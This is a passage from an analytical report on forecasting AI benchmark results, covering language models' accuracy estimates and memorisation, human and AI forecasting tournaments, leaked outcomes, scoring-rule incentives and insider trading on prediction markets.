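where a is a system's measured accuracy, e is the error of Claude's estimate, and r is the reliability of the measured accuracies, which corrects for the limited number of questions. If the systems' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points and Claude's errors have one of 10, K is 75%.

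However, K ignores any error that is the same for all systems on a benchmark. If Claude predicted every system's score 20 points too high, K would still be 100%. The same mistake would raise a program's Brier score before the first answer by as much as 0.04. A high K is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know which systems will do best on a new benchmark than to a team in the competition, where each benchmark usually has only one or two systems.

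Other language models were about as good as Claude at ranking systems. Shan and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon and compared 4,181 pairs of systems. The three models put 77 to 80% of the pairs in the right order, while always guessing that the newer system was better got 64% right. When every benchmark counted equally, the figures were 71 to 75% and 63%. Which leading model the program used mattered much less than whether it used one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse, with a typical error of 18.5 points on 71 cases, compared with 14.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 14.1 for Opus.

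Nearly all of Claude's ability to rank systems came from their names. Given the same sample questions, it ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly with only the name and 82.0% with the full description. When the name, developer and release date were removed, its typical error on the 71 cases rose from 14.1 points to 21.1, close to the 21.7 from always answering 50%.

Some of this is easy to infer from the systems' names, because a model with "mini" in its name is usually weaker than one with "pro". Shan and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical formula, to such words, version numbers, model sizes, developers and release dates. It ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly, so Claude had some information about the systems beyond what their names suggest.

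### How much is memory

Claude might have remembered the systems' published scores on these benchmarks, because all the systems and all seven benchmarks in the main analysis were older than its training cutoff of June 2026. Naming the benchmark in the prompt reduced Claude's typical error only from 14.1 to 13.6 points, but that does not rule out memory, because Claude may already have recognised the benchmark from the sample questions.

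Systems released after a model's training cutoff provide a better test. The table shows how much more accurately each language model ordered pairs than ordering them by release date would, in percentage points. The last two rows use scores collected by Epoch AI.

| Language model | What counts equally | Systems from before the cutoff | Systems from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Each pair | +16 | −7 |
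| GPT-4.1 | Each pair | +14 | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Each benchmark | +21 | −4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Each benchmark | +10 | +7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Each benchmark | +16 | +8 |

Every model's advantage shrank. Whether GPT-4.1 kept any advantage depends on how the pairs are counted. Opus kept about half of its advantage, although the figures were +14 and +10 with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives).

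Opus may have done worse on newer systems for reasons other than lost memory. The regression on names and dates, which cannot recall published results, got worse by about as much. Newer systems must therefore be harder to rank, perhaps because they are closer in ability. On systems released after the cutoff, Opus was only three points better than the regression, and the interval around that gap includes zero. Its advantage over ranking by release date came from correctly ranking systems from Anthropic and OpenAI against those from other developers. Within each of these two groups, it did no better than release date.

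Shan and colleagues also tested Opus on eight benchmarks released after its cutoff, whose results it could not have learned in training. It ordered pairs of systems correctly only two percentage points more often than ranking them by release date did (90% interval −1 to +6). Its estimates explained 49% of the variance between systems, but release dates alone explained 35%. On a new benchmark, much of what looks like knowledge of individual systems may come from the general rule that newer systems do better.

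If lost memory caused the whole fall from 16 points to 2, memory of published results would have provided nearly nine tenths of Opus's advantage over the release date. The regression's decline suggests the true share is smaller. People may also have tested different systems on the new benchmarks than on the older ones. A cleaner experiment would have Opus order the same older systems on benchmarks from before and after its cutoff.

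Shan and colleagues also predicted 383 scores from two numbers describing each system's general abilities, which they had estimated from its results on other benchmarks. Adding Claude's estimate cut the squared error by 42%, so that estimate contained information about how systems would do on the particular benchmark. Claude could have remembered their scores or worked out from the sample questions which systems would do well on them. The two numbers alone explained only 22% of the differences between systems, so Claude's estimate may also have made up for a weak statistical model.

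Looking up a newly released system's results works better than relying on a language model's knowledge. Published scores on other benchmarks ordered 83% of the pairs of newer systems correctly, more than either language model did. A competition entry could include such scores in its files if they existed when the team submitted it.

### When the entries differ

Claude's estimate helps most before the first answer. In 90 simulated competition runs, Shan and colleagues switched on and off the two parts of their program that use a language model.

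| Program | Competition score | Brier score before the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, starting at 50% | 0.2020 | 0.250 |
| Full program without Claude | 0.2012 | 0.250 |
| With question ratings only | 0.1992 | 0.244 |
| With estimate of the system's accuracy only | 0.1941 | 0.221 |
| With both | 0.1924 | 0.216 |

In another simulation, they ran the program from three starting points, which were 50%, Claude's estimate and the system's true accuracy. After about seven answers, all three versions had nearly the same error. Even the version that started from the true accuracy got worse at first, because it gave too much weight to the first few answers. Memory of published results can therefore give a program a large advantage before it has seen any answers, but hardly any after it has seen a few.

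The gain also depends on the benchmark. Shan and colleagues had kept 15 benchmarks out of development, and eight of these name their systems. Across those eight, using Claude's estimate changed the competition score by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.009 to +0.007. It helped on five benchmarks and hurt on three. Before the first answer, it lowered the Brier score by 0.059 on BertaQA but raised it by 0.056 on EHRFlowBench, a set of tasks involving electronic health records. The gains in the table may therefore be too high, as they come from benchmarks that the team had used in development.

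A system's reputation can even be misleading. Ergun and colleagues note that in some of the recorded tests, a positive result means that an attack on the system succeeded. Better-defended systems score lower on these tests, so a program that expects good systems to score highly will make an initial estimate on the wrong side of 50%.

Once a program knows a system's accuracy, it can improve further only by telling hard questions from easy ones. Language models are much worse at this than at estimating accuracy. On four of five large benchmarks, Opus's accuracy estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, while its difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was a test of factual recall. The statistical entry does not try to tell which questions are harder, so teams that do this well might keep an advantage even after 31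 answers.

### Differences between trial runs

During the competition, teams could test their programs in trial runs on hidden benchmarks, and Claude's estimate helped there too. Five of Shan and colleagues' runs used it without the question ratings. Before the first answer, their average Brier score on 39 distinct cases was 0.199, about a fifth below the 0.250 for a guess of 50%. The estimate reduced the error in 33 of the 39 cases, but the cases came from only seven benchmarks, and it increased the error on one of them.

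The overall scores from the same runs would have given the opposite impression, because the runs with Claude's estimate evidently drew harder cases. Three runs of an earlier version without a language model averaged 0.162, and the five later runs with Claude's estimate averaged 0.177, which is worse. Each run drew different cases, some much easier to predict than others. If a program's forecast equals a system's true accuracy, its Brier score is about 0.05 for a system that gets 95% of questions right and 0.25 for one that gets half right. Even after 31 answers, when the starting estimate hardly matters, the three earlier runs scored between 0.116 and 0.143 and the five later ones between 0.151 and 0.183.

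The two teams' own scores are also hard to compare. The statistical entry scored 0.188 in its only online run, and the run that Shan and colleagues selected scored 0.164. But their final program scored 0.130, 0.164 and 0.181 in three runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.026, so the draw of cases could easily explain the 0.024 gap between the teams. In the simulations, which are a better guide, the full program with Claude scored 0.1924 and the simple rule that starts at 50% scored 0.2020. That rule did as well as the statistical entry on public cases, so the true gap between the two entries is probably closer to 0.01, and smaller still on benchmarks that Claude knows little about.

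Scoring programs on the same cases makes such gaps much easier to detect. In the simulations, the two parts that use Claude improved the score by 0.0088, with a standard error of 0.0010 over 90 shared draws. With about five shared draws, the gain would be twice its standard error. If each program had its own draws, and scores varied as much as in the three trial runs, reaching that ratio would take about 70 runs per program. AIMS gives every submission a fresh draw, so one score from each team can't show which of two similar programs is better, even though each score covers up to 1,000 responses.

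## General forecasting tournaments as a comparison

Surveys on AI benchmarks have included too few questions to show whether some people are consistently better than others at predicting the results. The strongest evidence that forecasting skill varies between people and persists over time comes from world politics, where researchers have followed hundreds of people over hundreds of questions. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament on events such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The Good Judgment Project won, and its best performers were the first to be called superforecasters.

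### How long good forecasters stay good

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of the project's forecasters over two years and 199 questions. The average participant answered 121 questions and had a Brier score of 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for giving every possible answer an equal chance. Both scores are half the published ones, because the project used Brier's original scale. Participants chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

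After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted about 15 questions each. On the remaining questions, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a single question. The standard deviation of individuals' overall averages was 0.29 in the same units, so about 15 questions per person were enough to identify two groups that differed greatly for two years.

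The scores in Mellers and colleagues' study had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88. If that figure applies to someone who answered the average 121 questions, the noise variance on one question was about 16.5 times the variance in skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein's correlation of 0.75 implied a ratio of about 7. Mellers and colleagues excluded superforecasters and anyone with fewer than 30 predictions, which probably narrowed the range of skill and so raised the ratio. A score based on five independent benchmark questions would have a reliability of 0.23 at the higher ratio, compared with 0.42 at the lower one.

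The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in the first year. For the second year, the project put 60 of them into five teams of 12. If they had owed their success to luck, their performance would have fallen back towards the average. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of this. The table shows second-year Brier scores, again halved, for forecasts made at different stages of a question.

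| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their performance did not fall back toward the average for two years in a row.

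Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites a book co-written by Tetlock, which reports that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in the top 2% a year later. The most likely reason that so many more stayed is that superforecasters were put on elite teams. The project had assigned other forecasters to ordinary teams at random, and even those teams were more accurate than people working alone.

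Other estimates of persistence are lower. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations between seasons of only about 0.4 for ranks based on Brier scores, and of 0.25 and 0.18 for earnings in the project's prediction markets. In a later government tournament, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among paid online workers. At a correlation of 0.4, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average can expect to finish 0.8 standard deviations above average next time.

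Psychological tests can also help identify good forecasters. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that these tests were useful when few questions had resolved, but past accuracy became the better guide as more did. A yearly benchmark survey with five questions may never produce enough results for that to happen.

### Whether the skill carries over to benchmarks

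Skill at forecasting other subjects probably carries over to AI benchmarks to some extent. Mellers and colleagues found that people who did well on one region, question format or time span tended to do well on the others. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein review, calibration within an expert's speciality correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. The correlation was 0.31 for the ability to tell events that would happen from those that would not. If politics and AI benchmarks were related to the same degree, forecasters two standard deviations above average on politics would, on average, be 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations above average on benchmarks. That advantage is real but too small to reliably predict how well any one person would do.

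Some of what makes superforecasters accurate is of little use in a benchmark survey. How often people updated their forecasts correlated with accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.30 for time spent deliberating and 0.23 for a test of reasoning. Most benchmark surveys accept only one answer, so forecasters can't benefit from updating often.

Another habit, favoring the status quo, may hurt forecasts of AI benchmark results. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits most political questions, and 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one Metaculus contest resolved "no". But when several companies are racing to raise benchmark scores, the same caution makes forecasts too low on every benchmark at once. This would explain why the superforecasters of 2022, despite their general skill, gave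 the AI results less than half the probability that the experts did.

Knowledge of the field may also matter more for forecasting AI than for forecasting politics. The literature review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* suggests, with only 40% confidence, looking for machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting instead of relying on generalists.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

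ForecastBench tests the same general skill in AI systems, with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half the questions from public records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants see the market price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Entrants may search for information, train their own models and combine forecasts from several models.

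The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, which found that AI had likely matched superforecasters, covers several systems. The best, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results on questions from public records, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but the institute thinks AI systems may have a natural advantage there because those questions reward looking up a lot of data.

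The p-value for the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate was 0.41. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are compatible with equal accuracy, but they would also be common if those entries were slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison of human and AI forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections deserve an answer. The human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment considers many of the questions trivial, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

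The age of the human forecasts could bias the result in either direction. ForecastBench scores each market forecast relative to the market's accuracy, which lets it compare people in 2024 with systems in 2026. This works if the market was equally hard to beat in both years. If AI traders have since made prices more accurate, the comparison is unfair to the AI systems. The objection that the superforecasters worked alone is stronger, given how much teams helped in the Good Judgment Project, but ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of a group.

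Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was a little over 90% and the AI system's was at one point below 90%. Forecasting 100% instead of 90% improved the Brier score by only 0.01, so one such success is weak evidence of better judgment.

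### Whether anyone beats the market price

Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that top systems may be copying market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates what a system that did this would score. ForecastBench's index is 100 minus the square root of the adjusted Brier score, in percentage points, so higher is better. The table gives the index for market questions in August 2026.

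| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the baseline models by about 16 points, roughly twice the gap that then separated them from Cassi's system. They would still have done better to submit the price unchanged. Much of the spread across AI entries may therefore come from whether they had a price and how far they departed from it. Few benchmark questions have an active market, so the score with the price hidden better indicates how a simple model would do on them. However, competitors' systems have research tools that the baseline models lack.

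Dominus tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, it found 442 reliably worse than the market and none reliably better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price that entrants saw, but the tests used the price from the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. The newer price was harder to beat, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 88% score no better than the newer price and 75% score no better than the older one. The claim that no entry can beat the price entrants saw therefore goes further than the tests support.

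The superforecasters beat the newer price by 0.017 in Brier score (p = 0.017), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (p = 0.004). Dominus did not correct these p-values for multiple comparisons because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human reference from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention by leading on largely the same questions. The difference between the two forecasters is less than half its standard error, so the data cannot show which is better.

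### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a stricter contest between people and bots. In the second quarter of 2025, bots from 54 makers and 42 of Metaculus's own bots answered 348 questions on politics, economics, technology and other subjects. Each question was open to the bots for two hours. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their track records, answered a random sample of the same questions. The bots could not see their forecasts.

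Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it had selected on other questions to avoid rewarding luck. It measured the gap as 100 times the difference in log score. Over 93 questions the bots trailed by 20.0 points (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 28.6). On yes-or-no questions they trailed by 14.8 points, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 86% of the probability that the professionals gave it.

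All ten professionals also finished above every bot. They could read and discuss each other's forecasts, so their results are not independent evidence of skill. A weak forecaster could have done well by following the others.

Among the bots, the choice of language model mattered more than the instructions given to it. Metaculus gave the same simple prompt to many models, and the version using OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 bots. A version using GPT-4o fell from 4th place to 82nd in a year as newer models entered. Yet the bots' deficit against the professionals did not shrink over four successive quarters, in which it was 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. This is perhaps because Metaculus added question formats that were hard for bots and the professionals got better at working together.

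The gap between human and AI forecasters had narrowed by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions. People took the first two places, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer round, two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen's bot was 40th. With about fifty questions a season, a single finishing position is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Scott Alexander extended Metaculus's trend to July and estimated that the best AI systems would rate about 31 and the professionals 36. He expected them to be level in about six months.

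These results provide little direct evidence about benchmark forecasts. Metaculus's report on 2025 breaks down scores by question format and ForecastBench by question source, so neither breakdown isolates questions about AI. The public records that ForecastBench uses mainly cover economics, finance and conflict. A system could match superforecasters on all of these topics and still share their low expectations of AI progress.

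### Leaked outcomes and copied forecasts

Forecasters on ForecastBench and Metaculus predict events that have not happened yet, and their forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. Researchers who want quicker results often test a model on past events as if they had not happened yet. The outcome can then leak into the test, even if the model's training data contain nothing about it.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher testing a model in 2025 already has the answer, it must be "no". With benchmark questions, the same reasoning can reveal a "yes". If someone asks in 2026 whether a top score will pass 80% by 2030, and the question has already resolved, the score must have passed 80%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one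 published dataset and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction.

Search engines are another source of leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pages can also be updated while keeping their original dates. Tests on benchmark questions seem especially vulnerable to this because leaderboard owners add new scores to the same page. A search limited to early 2025 could return a page with scores from December of that year.

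Waiting for the outcome prevents these leaks, but it does not stop a system from copying other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point to a market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A language model that repeated the market's probability would look as skilled as the crowd even if it could not forecast anything on its own. Copying is sensible for someone who only wants a good probability, but it doesn't help with a new benchmark that no crowd has considered.

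Copying of market prices is hard to prove from the forecasts. Dominus found that one anonymous ForecastBench entry was within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters would often give nearly the same answer. A better test is to hide the price, as ForecastBench does with its own models.

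### How much room skill has

If events are mostly unpredictable, even the best forecaster can be only slightly better than a competent one. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than a simple statistical model when predicting American football games, and 6% less when predicting films' box-office revenue. The football model used home advantage and the teams' past results, and the film model used search traffic and the number of screens.

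Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. The market's advantage over the football model was also half as large as the gain from adding the teams' past results to home advantage, so it was not trivial. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at matches between winning and losing teams. They found errors of 13.0 points for one prediction market and 13.5 for the model, which is still a small difference.

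Alexander's main evidence comes from Metaculus, where the questions are mostly about world events. Professional forecasters there beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 in Brier score, while the sports markets beat it by only 0.04. This shows that world events are more predictable than football, but not that they leave more room for skill. In the Metaculus contest where 80% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", always saying 20% would have scored 0.16, which is 0.09 better than always saying 50%. If Alexander's questions had a similar mix, always saying 20% would account for most of the 0.13 without any knowledge of the individual questions. Goel and colleagues were asking how much a market adds to a simple model, which a comparison with 50% does not measure.

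Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Using rough analogies with chess and earlier forecasting advances, he estimates that if a market gave a 50% probability to an event that is going to happen, the best possible system would give it between 54% and 62%. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom his earlier essay quotes, expect that AI will be unable to forecast political events meaningfully better than trained people.

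For benchmark questions, the trend line is the equivalent of the football model. If Goel and colleagues' finding applies, people who know the current score and the recent trend should all forecast about equally well, and paying for better judgment would improve the forecasts very little.

Alexander thinks some questions about AI may be the opposite of a football match. His example is that someone who fully understood both AI and economics might be able to say almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Benchmark scores fit this description fairly well, because BenchPress's accuracy showed that an existing system's scores are fairly predictable. Most of the error in forecasts of next year's top score therefore comes from not knowing how capable the next systems will be.

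That leaves a lot of room for better forecasts, but forecasters may not differ much in skill. Outside forecasters mostly don't know what AI companies are training or how well it is going. If they all lack the same information, most of their error will be shared.

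## When differences in skill are worth measuring and rewarding

If forecasters share most of their error, an organiser who pays to find the best ones may gain little. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on five conditions, each of which the organiser can test on past questions or with a few calculations before offering a prize.

### Testing the conditions

Forecasting skill is worth measuring only where simple rules leave some error for a skilled person to remove. To check this, an organiser can take last year's questions, extend each trend using only the data available at the time, and compare the results with people's forecasts. The organiser should choose the rule before looking at the outcomes, because rules can disagree widely. For example, two ways of extending the FrontierMath trend gave 34% and 77% for the end of 2025. There is much more room for judgment in a case like this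 than when a system already has a dozen published scores for BenchPress to work from.

Forecasters' errors also have to differ in a lasting way. An organiser can test this by subtracting the group's average score on each question from each forecaster's score and checking whether the people who did well on one half of the questions also did well on the other. The halves should come from different years, so that an outlook that suited one year can't raise both scores.

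Measuring and rewarding differences in skill is worthwhile only if enough independent questions will resolve soon. To check this, the organiser can count the questions due to resolve within a year, estimate how correlated the gaps between forecasters' scores are across questions, and use both to calculate the effective number of questions.

For differences in skill to be worth measuring, better forecasts also have to be able to change a decision. Before collecting forecasts, the organiser can ask the people who will use them to write down what they would do at each probability. Suppose a hospital would start training its staff if the chance of an AI system passing a diagnostic benchmark next year were above 30%. If all the leading forecasters give between 60% and 90%, finding the best one will not change the hospital's decision.

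Finally, the best forecasters have to beat the median of all forecasts by enough to justify the effort of finding them. The organiser can test this by picking the top performers on earlier questions and comparing their average forecast on later questions with everyone's median. Using the same questions for both steps would overstate the top performers' skill, because some of their success would be due to luck.

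An invented example shows how to put a price on the gain. An agency will lose $1 million if an AI system becomes able to break into its network and the agency has not prepared. It should prepare if the probability is higher than the cost of preparing divided by $1 million. If the forecast is q and the true probability is p, the agency chooses wrongly only when that ratio lies between p and q. If the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, wrong choices cost the agency on average

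$1 million × (q − p)² / 2.

The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's expected Brier penalty, so forecasts that beat the median by 0.02 Brier points are worth $10,000 per decision. Recruiting 100 experts for two years at the panel's fee of $2,000 each per year would cost $400,000, which the agency would recover after 40 such decisions. A government with $100 million at stake would, on average, recover that cost after one decision.

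### How many questions a contest needs

In another invented example, one forecaster is truly better than another by 0.02 Brier points per question, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.15/√n. The table shows the probability that the better forecaster is ahead, assuming the average difference follows a bell curve. The last two columns allow for a correlation r between questions.

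| Questions | Independent | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 57% |
| 50 | 83% | 65% | 57% |
| 200 | 97% | 66% | 57% |

Five questions, about as many as the yearly benchmark surveys include, identify the better forecaster only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Two hundred questions are enough if they are independent, but even a correlation of 0.1 between them removes most of the benefit of the extra questions.

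Picking a winner from a large field is harder still. Aldous simulated a contest with 100 independent questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate ones never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate ones happened to err toward the actual outcomes. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though less often than one might expect. Aldous notes that real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction, whereas the simulated errors were independent. The result may therefore exaggerate how often a mediocre forecaster wins by luck.

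### Why a prize for first place distorts forecasts

Paying forecasters in proportion to a proper score, such as the Brier score, makes honesty their best strategy, but offering a prize only for first place does not.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that applies easily to benchmarks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the top score on a test will pass 80% this year. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 against 0.41 for each of the others. But she cannot win a contest for the best Brier score, because Bob comes first if the top score passes 80% and Charlie comes first if it does not. If she says 100% instead, her expected Brier score worsens to 0.50, but her chance of winning rises from zero to 50%.

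More questions help only if they are independent. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether each event in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. For benchmarks, the coin could stand for a fast or a slow year. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and expects a log score of −0.69 per question. Someone who bets on a fast year, saying 67% every time, expects −0.64 if right and −0.87 if wrong, which averages about −0.75. But if the honest forecaster competes on twenty questions against two gamblers, one betting on a fast year and the other on a slow year, the honest forecaster wins only about 18% of the time and each gambler about 41%. With more questions, the honest forecaster wins even less often.

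Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Contestants who are ahead have an incentive to be cautious instead. When MacKay led the York football contest with a few matches left, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Collecting all forecasts before the first question resolves prevents this kind of late adjustment, but not exaggeration from the start.

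Forecasters have the most incentive to exaggerate in short contests. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five numerical questions. Answering honestly, this forecaster had a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, not much better than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting the answers to two questions raised the chance to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting an answer helped much less.

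A contest that ranks people by their average Brier score also rewards them for skipping hard questions. A forecaster who averages 0.16 can expect their average to worsen if they answer a question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Organisers often most need help with these questions. Requiring everyone to answer everything removes the problem, but busy experts may then decline to take part.

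### Prizes that keep forecasters honest

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied a forecaster who cares about both the score and beating a rival. Such a forecaster should usually report probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than they believe, which can make someone well calibrated look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how a decision maker can correct for this by adjusting the reported probabilities, but the correction requires some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win, which an organiser seldom knows. Encouraging forecasters to cooperate weakens the incentive to exaggerate, but makes it harder to tell whose skill produced the result.

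The simplest remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to a proper score, but this gives forecasters little incentive to work hard. If a question pays $10 times one minus the Brier score, and the true probability is 50%, someone who says 50% expects $7.50 and someone who says 60% expects $7.40. Few people would spend an hour on research to gain ten cents. Witkowski and colleagues add that many small payments are costly to administer and attract less attention than one large prize.

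Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each person the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's. Forecasters can't influence the others' scores, so they still expect to earn the most by reporting their true probabilities. At $100 per Brier point, Alice would expect to gain $16 while Bob and Charlie would expect to lose $8 each. The payments add up to zero, which suits an organiser with a fixed budget. Volunteers may not accept a contest where they can lose money, but the organiser can address this by giving everyone a fixed sum first.

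Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless chance helps to choose the winner. They therefore turn the same difference into lottery odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of the others' scores),

where the score is one minus the Brier score. Alice's chance is 39% if she is honest and 30% if she says 100%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. With several questions, the organiser averages these chances. Honesty remains the best strategy even when the questions are correlated, which matters for benchmarks.

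But the lottery usually gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster, so it would be a poor way to choose whom to hire. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Among the 413 people on AI Digest's leaderboard, a perfect forecaster would have had less than a 0.5% chance.

Witkowski and colleagues also propose a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. The guarantee of honesty applies only if forecasters believe the questions are independent, and few would believe that about a dozen benchmarks in the same year. If the questions were identical, no contest could reliably identify the best forecaster, no matter how many questions it included.

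Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many independent questions such contests need. To pick someone within 0.1 Brier points of the best among 100 forecasters, the original analysis required about a million questions. Their tighter analysis reduces this to tens of thousands. They also propose a method that draws the winner at random, with odds that favour higher total scores. By the same rough calculation, it needs only several hundred questions, though forecasters may still shade their answers slightly, within a known limit. But a margin of 0.1 is very wide, and narrowing it to 0.02 takes 25 times as many questions, which is more than 10,000 even with this method. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest could need fewer questions, but a yearly survey falls far short of them.

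### Inside information, unpublished results and revised scores

Employees of AI companies can know a score before the public does, so they could top a leaderboard on benchmark questions without any skill at forecasting. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that a handful of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* cites an analysis that flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. The analysts relied on signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets, which a confident outsider could also produce. The evidence is firmer in one case, in which OpenAI dismissed an employee after an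 internal investigation found that they had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets.

*Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) describes insider trading as a problem growing well beyond AI. Some companies, including Apple, have responded with rules for their staff (AppleInsider, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*, 2026). Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have courted people with inside knowledge, on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative. That argument is reasonable if the aim is an accurate probability, since an employee who has seen an unreleased score of 85% knows more than any outside expert. But it fails if the aim is to find people who will forecast well next year, perhaps about another company's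 models. An organiser can serve both aims by asking entrants where they work and publishing insiders' forecasts separately, with no prize, but can't enforce this if entrants are anonymous.

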